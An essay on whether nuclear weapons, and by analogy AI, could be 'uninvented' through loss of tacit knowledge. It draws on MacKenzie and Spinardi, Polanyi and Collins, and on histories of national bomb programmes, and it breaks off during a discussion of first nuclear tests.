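# Could nuclear weapons be uninvented, and could AI? Lost skill, stored knowledge and the reversibility of restraint

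## Written knowledge, hands-on skill, and how bombs and AI models are made

A technology is uninvented when people have lost so much of the practical skill behind it that making it again would be closer to reinventing it than to copying it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that this could happen to nuclear weapons, because designing and building them takes skill that passes from person to person and disappears if nobody practises it. Their article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), contradicted the common view that such inventions are permanent.

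The same question applies to artificial intelligence (AI). If governments or companies stopped developing it, the ability to do so might fade with the people who have it, or might be preserved in files until somebody wanted it again. Which of these happens depends largely on what kind of knowledge the technology requires.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". People can store it in a document or computer file, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated completely explicitly", so no document or file can convey all of it. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but couldn't explain in words. A parent teaches a child to ride by showing them what to do rather than giving them a list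 of instructions, and the child makes many mistakes while learning.

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*. *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on dozens of small muscular movements without attending to them. Anyone who concentrates on the movements instead will ride worse or fall off. An observer with a camera can identify some of the movements, which may help in training, but a learner who has mastered each one still has to find the knack of combining them. The teacher's instructions always leave part of the skill for the pupil to work out alone. Polanyi thought the same was true of intellectual skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of every disease from a textbook and still be no use until they have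 practised at the bedside.

Polanyi also had a political motive. According to Dennis's historical account in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared the state planning of science, and no state could take over knowledge this personal.

Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge ultimately rests on tacit knowledge, since somebody has to understand the words. The sociologist Harry Collins gives the example of a student solving an equation. The student follows written rules such as "change side, change sign", but also relies on rules that no textbook prints, such as that *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint. A manual works for readers who already have the skills its writer took for granted, and after a long enough gap there may be no such readers.

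### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

Collins also supplied the best-known evidence that tacit knowledge matters in modern science. In 1970, while looking for a subject for his master's thesis, he wandered around the laboratories of the University of Essex and found a group trying to replicate a new laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He had not heard of Polanyi until a referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge.

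The device was the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Physicists wanted more power from gas lasers and tried to get it by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the electric current that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses of current across the tube instead of along it, and kept the solution classified until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

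Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build the TEA laser spread. He found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one and interviewed their staff, then did the same at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. Nobody he interviewed had got a laser working from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory except the original one had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or taking on someone who had worked there. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long stay. People who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser could not pass the skill on. His interviewees described two such attempts, and both failed.

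The details show what the written instructions lacked. One laboratory gave out the equations for the shape of the electrodes and also gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this too difficult and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well. In another case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. The experts could not have written these things down, because they did not know them. One physicist had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

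The study should be read with some caution. Researchers left some information out of their published articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing and never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins also thought his case suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and nobody had learned its skills as a student. And he did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. By the time he wrote, a far more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American university was building a laser from it, though the university had started by telephoning the article's authors.

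### Detecting a skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge isn't written down, so researchers have to infer it, sometimes from experts whose judgment goes beyond any rules they can state. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. One had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Such testimony is suggestive, but the people giving it have an interest in the answer. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that some of it had served the campaign against a nuclear test ban, and that some might be the self-justification of an elite whose jobs were at risk.

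Attempts to copy a technology are a harder test of whether written instructions are enough. If they were, a competent group with the instructions and materials should be able to reproduce it without much trouble. When such groups fail repeatedly and then succeed after working beside someone who can do it, the instructions were probably incomplete.

A later case shows the strength of this test and how long it can take to give a result. Physicists in Moscow had reported since about 1980 that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. They put the quality factor, or Q, the usual measure of this, as high as 400 million. Western laboratories could not get above about 50 million, and some doubted the Russians. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Moscow physicist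 for another week, without success. In June 1999, after a further week with the same visitor, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. It got a similar figure from American-grown sapphire. This was evidence against the explanation, reasonable until then, that the Russians simply had special crystals. One member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

A copy can fail for several reasons, including bad materials and poor equipment. Even when it fails because knowledge is missing, that knowledge may not be tacit.

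### Secret, unwritten and unwritable

Knowledge can be missing from a document because somebody is hiding it, because nobody has written it down yet, or because nobody can. Only the last two kinds are tacit, since a secret can be completely explicit.

The plans of the first atomic bombs are the obvious example of knowledge that can be written down. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and a Soviet spy, gave a courier a description of the bomb and a detailed diagram. These papers were among the most secret in the world, but everything in them was in words and drawings that a stranger could copy. Fuchs also illustrates tacit knowledge. When investigators showed him photographs of the suspected courier, Harry Gold, he hesitated, and he recognised Gold only after seeing a film of him walking. Polanyi used the episode to show that we recognise people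 by features we cannot list.

Iran's uranium programme once lacked knowledge that could have been written down but wasn't. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how its engineers had ample information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet many of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. At 60,000 revolutions a minute or more, a trace of sweat was enough to wreck a centrifuge. Carrigan uses the story to show how much tacit knowledge matters, and it does show that, but a short instruction to wear fabric gloves would have supplied what was missing. Without it, the programme lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

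Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge. An experimenter does something a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. As a science matures, people often work out what they were doing and write it down. Collins contrasts unrecognized knowledge with abilities such as speaking one's native language in acceptable sentences, which people learn by imitation and which may never be put into words. People disagree about whether any knowledge is permanently impossible to write down. Some philosophers and scientists expect the study of the brain to explain every skill eventually, while others think that abilities like language belong to a society and will not be found in any one brain.

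Collins's view of where the boundary lies changed a lot after the laser study. He later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. According to the publisher's summary of his *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort, somatic is what the body can do, like balancing on a bicycle, and collective is what belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. Collins argued in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that only the collective kind resists explanation as far as anyone can foresee. A lot of what the laser builders had to learn in person was relational. This weakens the lesson people usually draw from the laser study, because much of what the literature lacked could have been written down.

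He also counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition does not. The grouping makes sense for a sociologist studying how knowledge spreads, because a newcomer needs to talk to someone who knows, whether the obstacle is secrecy or an unwritten habit. It is less helpful for asking what can be lost, because a secret report in a safe can still be read after its authors die, while an unwritten habit is lost with them unless somebody asks about it in time. A skill that can't be written down lasts only if there is an unbroken line of people who practise it.

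Codification also shifts the line between tacit and explicit knowledge by turning tacit knowledge into a manual, a computer program or a machine. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make the reaction work. Laboratories now buy a machine, though their staff still need training to use it.

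### What goes into a bomb and what goes into a model

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting atoms in a chain reaction. A country that wants one needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction. Making it takes large industrial plants, and when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, control over this material had been the most prominent barrier to the spread of the bomb. The country also needs a design. The general principles have been public for decades, but working drawings require much more detail. It needs people and resources too, and Dennis lists physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, money, and institutions able to manage large-scale construction. Finally, testing shows designers whether a device behaves as they predicted, though it is not always indispensable. The United States did not test its uranium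 bomb before using it on Hiroshima, because it did not have enough uranium for a second.

The finished weapon is a physical object that ages. Its radioactive materials decay, its chemicals decompose, its metal corrodes and some parts slowly change shape. The owner has to inspect it regularly and replace deteriorated parts, and a replacement is never quite the same as the original. Dennis estimates that just keeping such weapons in existence costs millions, if not billions, of dollars a year.

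A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, has different ingredients. The physical ingredient is specialised chips, tens of thousands or more, in data centres with the electricity to run and cool them. Developers also need data, mostly enormous amounts of text, but also images, computer programs and worked examples of the behaviour they want. They need code to feed the data through the chips and coordinate them. They need methods for structuring the model and for deciding which data to train on, in what proportions and in what order. And they need people who can judge which experiments are worth running or notice that a training run is going wrong.

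Training is a long series of small corrections. The model makes a prediction, the code measures the error, and a calculation adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the next prediction will be slightly better. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, and they fit in a file. It is hard to say whether such a file counts as explicit knowledge, since nobody can identify the model's skills by reading the weights, but it can certainly be copied.

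A copy of an AI model's file is identical to the original and takes no skill to make. It needs only storage space, whereas a second bomb needs more fissile material and another round of careful manufacture. The file does not decay as a warhead does, provided someone moves it to new storage before the old storage fails. Anyone who has the file can use the model without repeating the training, though they still need chips and compatible software to run it. Having the file is not enough to know how to train a better model.

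## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Huntington, Nye and colleagues (1983) wrote in *Living with Nuclear Weapons* that the discovery of nuclear weapons, like the discovery of fire, "cannot be undone". They added that even if governments destroyed every arsenal, people would still know how to reinvent the weapons. They were repeating the conventional wisdom, in a book written for the general public at the request of Harvard University's president.

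The American writer Jonathan Schell had defended the same view at more length a year earlier. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) imagined a council that tried to keep the world non-nuclear by burning the blueprints and technical manuals along with everything else. He thought it would fail because people who knew the physics could easily recreate them. Scientific findings are hard to lose, he argued, because people can always examine the physical world again. Several scientists often make the same discovery independently, but no poets are recorded as having independently written the same poem.

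MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted this about physics but disputed the step from physics to blueprints. Physicists can replace a burnt manual only if theory and the surviving documents contain everything the original makers knew. If the makers relied on skills they never wrote down, the new manual will have the same gaps as the old one. The Harvard authors also talked of reinvention, but *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* points out in a note that they assumed the necessary knowledge would still exist intact. In other words, they assumed that all of it was explicit.

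### Four premises and a conclusion

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, started from the opposite assumption. They did not number their premises, but the argument has four:

1. Explicit knowledge is not enough to design and build a nuclear weapon.
2. The rest of the knowledge is tacit. It lives in people, who pass it on by working together.
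3. Skill decays when nobody practises it, and dies with its holders unless they train successors. After a hiatus of about two generations it might be gone.
4. Creating a tacit skill again need be no easier than creating it the first time.

If all four are true, later makers would have to reinvent the weapons, whatever drawings, instructions and old hardware remained.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, and most of the article is evidence for it. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the wartime work at Los Alamos, their interviews with weapons designers and the histories of later bomb programmes. They thought the evidence strong but not conclusive, and raised several doubts themselves. The wartime laboratory clearly needed more than nuclear physics, but perhaps the rest was just explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They read the historical record as evidence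 against this, though historians had not been investigating the question. Almost every later programme also had to produce its own fissile material, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. And most of the designers they interviewed had worked on advanced warheads, which have little margin for error compared with simpler, larger weapons.

Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. Three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. The argument may therefore apply mainly to a country's first atomic bomb.

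Codification could also undermine premise 1, because a country can now buy computers, software and precision equipment that do what the first bomb-makers had to do by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that this made the work easier. But Iraq had bought much of what it wanted and still failed to build a bomb by 1991, which they thought showed that equipment could not replace skilled people.

The people in premise 2 form a community. Junior designers learn beside senior ones for years, and colleagues examine every design at length before it goes into production. So a single retired designer with a good memory would not preserve the whole skill. Factory workers have some of it too, because written specifications always leave something to the judgment of whoever makes the part.

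The "two generations" in premise 3 is only an example rather than a calculated figure. It is about right as the time for the last practitioners to die, since somebody who finished training at thirty, just before the hiatus, would be ninety after sixty years. But the loss would be gradual, so a short hiatus would do much less damage than a long one. After ten years most of the designers would still be alive and could teach others, though they would be out of practice.

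Premise 4 depends on a difference between copying and relearning. Copying a book is far easier than writing one, because the copyist has every word of it. When a skill has died out, its products and perhaps some notes may survive, but there is no complete set of instructions to follow. The paper's example is the Palaeolithic skill of shaping flint into tools, long extinct in industrial societies, which some archaeologists believe they have recovered. One of their methods is to piece the original stone back together from the finished tool and the discarded flakes, which reveals something of how the maker worked. Even so, they cannot be sure that they strike the stone as their ancestors did. People can therefore recover a lost skill, but they have to do research to recover it, and they may end up with a different skill.

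### How much the thesis claims

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense", and that making them again would have some of the characteristics of reinvention. They did not say that the weapons would become impossible or that anyone would forget the physics. Short of a social catastrophe, they thought, explicit knowledge cannot be lost once it is widely spread and stored, and after fifty years of publication much of the knowledge relevant to the bomb was permanently public. They did not estimate how long making the weapons again would take, and they left aside whether a hiatus was desirable, likely or durable.

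MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore disagree with Schell mostly about time. Schell imagined a clock showing how long people could be sure of having before a nuclear holocaust. If governments took their warheads off the launchers, the clock would show the time needed to put them back, or to manufacture more if the warheads had been destroyed. He did not believe that destroying blueprints and manuals as well would add many years. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a long hiatus would add the time needed to relearn the lost skills. Schell also thought that no generation could ever safely put the clock away, and their argument does not contradict this.

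### Three advantages for later bomb-makers

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty of starting again, and each weakens a different premise.

A later programme would already know that an atomic bomb can be built. In the early 1940s, British and American physicists were confident of this, but few of their French, German and Soviet colleagues seem to have been. The German and Soviet governments were not convinced until 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Hiroshima settled the question, and the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Britain's test in 1952 had a similar but milder effect in France, where many people had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb.

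Knowing what has worked also tells people where to direct their efforts. The Americans had produced two fissile materials and made both work in weapons, so the Soviet programme could concentrate on one of them at first without worrying that it was a dead end. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child whose older siblings can ride bicycles. The child still has to learn, but won't conclude from the first few falls that riding is impossible.

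All this weakens premise 4, that recreating a skill may be no easier than creating it the first time. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, had to find out whether a bomb could be built as well as how to build one. No later programme would face the first uncertainty, however long the gap, because people will not forget Hiroshima.

A ban on nuclear weapons would also leave related skills in use outside the weapons laboratories, which weakens premise 3, that skill dies with its holders. Workers in the nuclear power industry handle and machine fissile materials and know their chemistry. Reactor designers, like bomb designers, have to predict how neutrons behave in those materials, although reactors need a steady chain reaction rather than an explosion. Other specialists study how to shape blast waves from conventional explosives, for anti-tank weapons, mining and the manufacture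 of diamonds.

There is better evidence that experience with conventional explosives helps people design nuclear weapons than that experience with reactors does. James Tuck, a British physicist who made an important contribution at Los Alamos, had previously worked on armour-piercing charges. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb project, had studied explosives during the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi found it curious that they knew of no historical case in which experience of reactor design had helped anyone design a bomb. They suggested that in the well-documented programmes separate groups had done the two jobs at the same time. After a long hiatus in weapons work, however, a country that had run reactors for fifty years would begin with experienced reactor designers, and might well move some of them to weapons.

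The remaining advantage is that a crude weapon might take much less skill than the ones countries have built. Every well-documented programme after 1945 seems to have treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. None of them had much reason to economise on design either, because fissile material cost so much more than design work. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford reached 45,000, and the plutonium cost about a billion dollars at 1940s prices. With so much at stake, the designers took great care to make sure the first explosions succeeded.

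The historical evidence for premise 1, that explicit knowledge is not enough, comes from people who had set themselves a demanding task. It shows how much skill they used, which may be more than a weapon requires. A terrorist group or a government that had obtained fissile material illegally and would accept an unreliable weapon might need less.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone with fissile material could make a crude bomb using public knowledge and easily obtained equipment. Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb, dismissed the secret garage-built bomb as a myth. Taylor later joined four other specialists in a more cautious analysis. They still thought terrorists could build a bomb, but only with direct help from people who knew several quite different technical fields, and they expected difficulties unless those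 people had done such work before. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped the later account was closer to the truth, but they could not rule out an easier route because, as far as they knew, nobody had ever tried.

### Why lost skill would not be enough

Because of these advantages, MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think governments could uninvent the bomb just by waiting for its designers to die. Governments would also have to control fissile material and change what states want.

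Fissile material needs to be controlled because a group might be able to make a crude weapon without much skill, in which case getting the material would be the main obstacle. The paper called for urgent improvements amid reports that control of such material had broken down in the former Soviet Union.

Losing the skill to build a bomb makes one more expensive but doesn't make states want it less, so their interests still matter. A government that knows a bomb is possible and wants one badly enough can pay people to relearn how to make it. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how inventors win support by getting other people to adopt new goals. They thought uninvention would need a similar process that created new goals and new social groups, and that persuading governments would not be enough. They said little about how this might happen,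 and admitted that they had not begun to sketch how to make the abandonment of nuclear weapons permanent.

This is the least developed part of the argument, and it brings them fairly close to Schell. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they wrote that the obstacles to lasting disarmament were ultimately political. Schell had also concluded that only a political solution could last, but he expected no help from forgetting, while they expected it to buy time for political arrangements to work.

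Later scholars have tried to fill the gap. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes about "unmaking" a whole nuclear weapons complex, including its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. The erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of this process.

### Tacit knowledge as friction

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction in a physical system, because it slows things down and may add some stability to an otherwise unstable situation. Trial and error takes time even for a rich state in a hurry. They expected rearmament after a long hiatus to take considerable effort, even for a state that still had detailed records of its old weapons.

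Delay is useful partly because it gives other countries a chance to notice an attempt to rearm. A state that had lost its skills would have to recruit staff and run experiments, and if it had also given up its fissile material, it would have to build large plants. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that with open borders, inspection from the air and capable intelligence agencies, it "begins to be imaginable" that others would detect the attempt before it succeeded.

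The evidence they cite on detection is mixed. Inspectors later found that outside estimates of South Africa's secret programme had been broadly accurate. American intelligence agencies seem to have underestimated how serious Iraq was in the late 1980s, despite plenty of evidence that it had a programme. Both countries were building a capability for the first time, so they are a reasonable guide to a state that had lost all its skills. A state only ten years into a hiatus could work faster, with fewer new people, and would be harder to catch. Detection would also achieve little unless other states were willing and able to act on it, which the authors called "quite another matter". The difficulty of rebuilding slows the states trying to catch up as well as the one that starts first, so it does not guarantee that nobody will race.

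### Losing the skill by accident

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it rather utopian to expect governments to uninvent nuclear weapons deliberately, by giving them up and letting the skill disappear. They found it more plausible that nuclear states would uninvent their weapons by accident, losing much of the tacit knowledge while keeping the bombs.

The likely cause was a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and Russia had already stopped testing when the article appeared, and the declared nuclear powers had promised to negotiate a permanent ban. Tests had been an independent check on designers' judgment, because people seldom disagreed about whether a bomb had gone off properly, even when they argued about why. Without tests, new designers would have to learn mainly from computer models and from colleagues whose own experience of testing was further and further in the past.

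People interviewed for the paper remembered something like this from an earlier moratorium. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958, and some senior staff left towards the end. Those who remained increasingly trusted their calculations, and one interviewee said people began "to lose touch with reality". Once testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their warheads, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal. Three years was far too short for the skill to die out, so the episode is better evidence that designers can become overconfident without tests and might not find out.

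Somebody would still have to judge whether changes from ageing and repair mattered. After a few decades, a country might have thousands of warheads and nobody who had seen one of their own designs tested. The warheads might work, but the country would have less reason to be sure of it, and designing a new type would be riskier.

Some people inside the laboratories took this seriously. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former members to discuss its future. One of them suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. The published record contains no objection. Another senior figure at Los Alamos imagined a team twenty years later noticing that a stored weapon looked different and asking the laboratory whether the weapon was still safe and would still work. He wondered whether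 the team could rely on the answer, and MacKenzie and Spinardi said they did not know.

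## Evidence from bomb programmes that documents are not enough

To show that explicit knowledge is not enough to make a nuclear weapon, MacKenzie and Spinardi use evidence from inside a few secret programmes, starting with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

### Los Alamos outgrew its plans

Physicists understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb before Los Alamos opened. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures, with a good deal of the mathematics. Some of his colleagues thought little else remained to be done. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once somebody had produced the plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, had written in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve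 the theoretical problems.

In the autumn of 1942, the experimental physicist John Manley drew up the first plans for the laboratory, with room for 18 physicists, 25 assistants and secretaries, and little else. Oppenheimer enlarged the plans only slightly. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that made it. But the staff also kept finding that jobs were harder than they had expected. They had planned to buy a gun from the military that would fire one piece of fissile material into another, and ended up designing most of it themselves. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from reactors released far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples studied earlier, which ruled out a plutonium gun. Oppenheimer's colleagues had to persuade him not to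 resign. The alternative was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium, but few of the physicists knew the relevant branch of physics well. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources, the physicists' early work on implosion was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in the motion of fluids, supplied most of the simple, intuitive ideas they lacked.

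Some of what Los Alamos had to learn could be written down. The trouble with plutonium came from a missing measurement, which could be recorded in a few words once someone had made it. Taylor's intuition is a better example of tacit knowledge. Los Alamos also had no earlier bomb to copy, so its history cannot show whether good plans would have saved most of the work.

### What the designers could not calculate

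By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. These programs were the written knowledge most likely to replace experience, but laboratory staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi, in interviews limited to unclassified matters, that the programs left a lot out. One designer said that even the most modern ones lacked "major pieces of physics". Another estimate was that the programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

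Designers therefore relied on tests to correct their calculations. They counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured yield, the energy the explosion released, came within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a computer program predicted the right yield and nobody knew why. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests were done mainly to improve the designers' understanding and models rather than to test a particular weapon.

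Deciding how far to trust a calculation took judgment, which people acquired slowly. A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another counted about seventy. Production plants also relied on the designers' judgment, asking the laboratory whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

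The designers could be suspected of stressing judgment to defend their jobs or to campaign against a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgment. Nor did the computing specialists, who might have had an interest in claiming that their programs were sufficient. This is a reasonable answer, although the specialists worked for the same laboratories and presumably wanted them to survive. It does not establish how much experience a simpler weapon would need, because the ten years of training were for work on advanced warheads.

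### Copying from plans and from people

The spread of the bomb is a more direct test of whether documents are enough. If they were, a country with good ones should have found the design work easy. The table gives the approximate dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled in 1995.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test or weapon | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
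| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 |
| Israel | about 1957 (uncertain) | about 1968 (weapon, uncertain) | about 11 | unclear |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | none known in 1995 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (weapon) | 8 | none known in 1995 |
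| Pakistan | about 1974 (uncertain) | date unknown in 1995 | unknown | none known in 1995 |

The Soviet programme had documents from Los Alamos but nobody who had worked there. In the second half of 1945 the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, and a few trusted colleagues received the description and diagram that Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

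Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the design laboratory and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his people "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". The engineering seems to have caused the most trouble, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as his deputy to run it. The copy exploded in 1949. Khariton had an interest in crediting his own team rather than a spy, but the size of the laboratory and the late arrival of the engineers fit his account.

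Britain also had experienced people, as more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory, with much help from Fuchs, who remembered the work unusually well and had kept some papers. They hoped to duplicate the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work".

The British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but between them they had not done every job there, and their knowledge of how to work plutonium was "sketchy". They had to repeat experiments because they no longer had the numerical results. They also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off carrying a complete weapon. In 1944 British planners had expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than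 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Britain tested its first bomb that October.

These two histories support the claim that plans are hard to use without the skills of the people who drew them. The comparison between them supports it less well, because Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union despite being the only one of the two with experienced staff. This is probably because Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. But if money and priority can outweigh the experience of twenty people, the length of a programme is a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge it lacked.

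France and China seem to have produced their own designs. The French project had more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and about three times as many in 1959. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb but broke that promise. It did send two weapons designers, whom their Chinese hosts remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the designers left in 1960, the Chinese recovered useful information from papers the two men had shredded.

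### When the fissile material was already there

Most of these dates include the time spent making fissile material. In two cases, however, the designers had material that somebody else had made.

One was Livermore, which opened in September 1952. It could draw on the American stock of fissile material, and staff with the right clearances could read whatever Los Alamos had written down. Only a small minority of the staff seem to have designed a nuclear weapon before. Los Alamos resented the criticism it had received from Teller, Livermore's founder, and the bad relations between the laboratories made it harder to work together in person.

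Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first left the tower that had held the bomb standing. A hydrogen bomb test the following year produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, calls this an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon without hands-on experience. It is a weaker test than it would have been if Livermore had been trying to reproduce a Los Alamos bomb. Livermore deliberately chose not to, and its first two devices used a different fissile material from those Los Alamos had relied on. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this was part of the reason they failed. Experienced designers might have recognised a bad idea sooner, but they might also have failed at something equally new.

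Pakistan's programme is a closer test of whether a country can build a bomb by copying a design. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb, reportedly one that China had successfully exploded in 1966. The Pakistanis still took several years to master it. An American official reportedly said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds that, if news reports can be trusted, China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks the design and the uranium together did very little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

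If this is true, a government with proven plans and ready-made material still needed years to learn to build a bomb. This is the strongest case for the thesis but one of the worst documented, since the evidence is largely leaks and journalism about a secret programme.

### Iraq's well-equipped failure

Iraq tried in the 1980s to buy machines that would do the work of skilled people. It collected the open literature, obtained computer programs and bought specialised equipment from companies in six Western countries and Japan. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors examined Iraq's bomb programme in unprecedented detail.

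They found no bomb and no finished design. Iraqi designers had produced at least five versions, which an American weapons designer judged "all primitive", though each was better than the one before. MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly blame a shortage of skilled people, which held up both uranium enrichment and weapon design. They also cite Israel's 1981 bombing of the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium. The bombing left the Iraqis with the harder job of separating uranium.

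The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) offers a different explanation in *Botching the Bomb*. He argues that Iraq's scientists made good progress until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control in the mid-1980s. Kamel set rival groups to duplicate each other's work and demanded changes that made earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor of the rushed machine cracked on its first run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had not made any weapons-grade uranium.

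Hymans thinks that Iraq could probably have used its equipment to build a bomb within a couple of years if its team had been motivated and professional. On either account, the equipment was no use without capable people. But if Iraq failed because its people lacked skills that only experience could give them, any country rebuilding after a hiatus would face the same obstacle, whereas a well-run country could expect to do much better if the cause was Kamel's bullying.

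### First tests that worked

The most obvious objection to the thesis is that almost every country that seriously tried to explode a nuclear device did so at the first attempt. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first test up to 1995 succeeded. They had heard rumours of a failed Indian test before the successful one of 1974, but an informed source told them the rumours were false. The first clear exception came in 2006, when North Korea's test fizzled. According to Hymans, American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that the country had one or two weapons.

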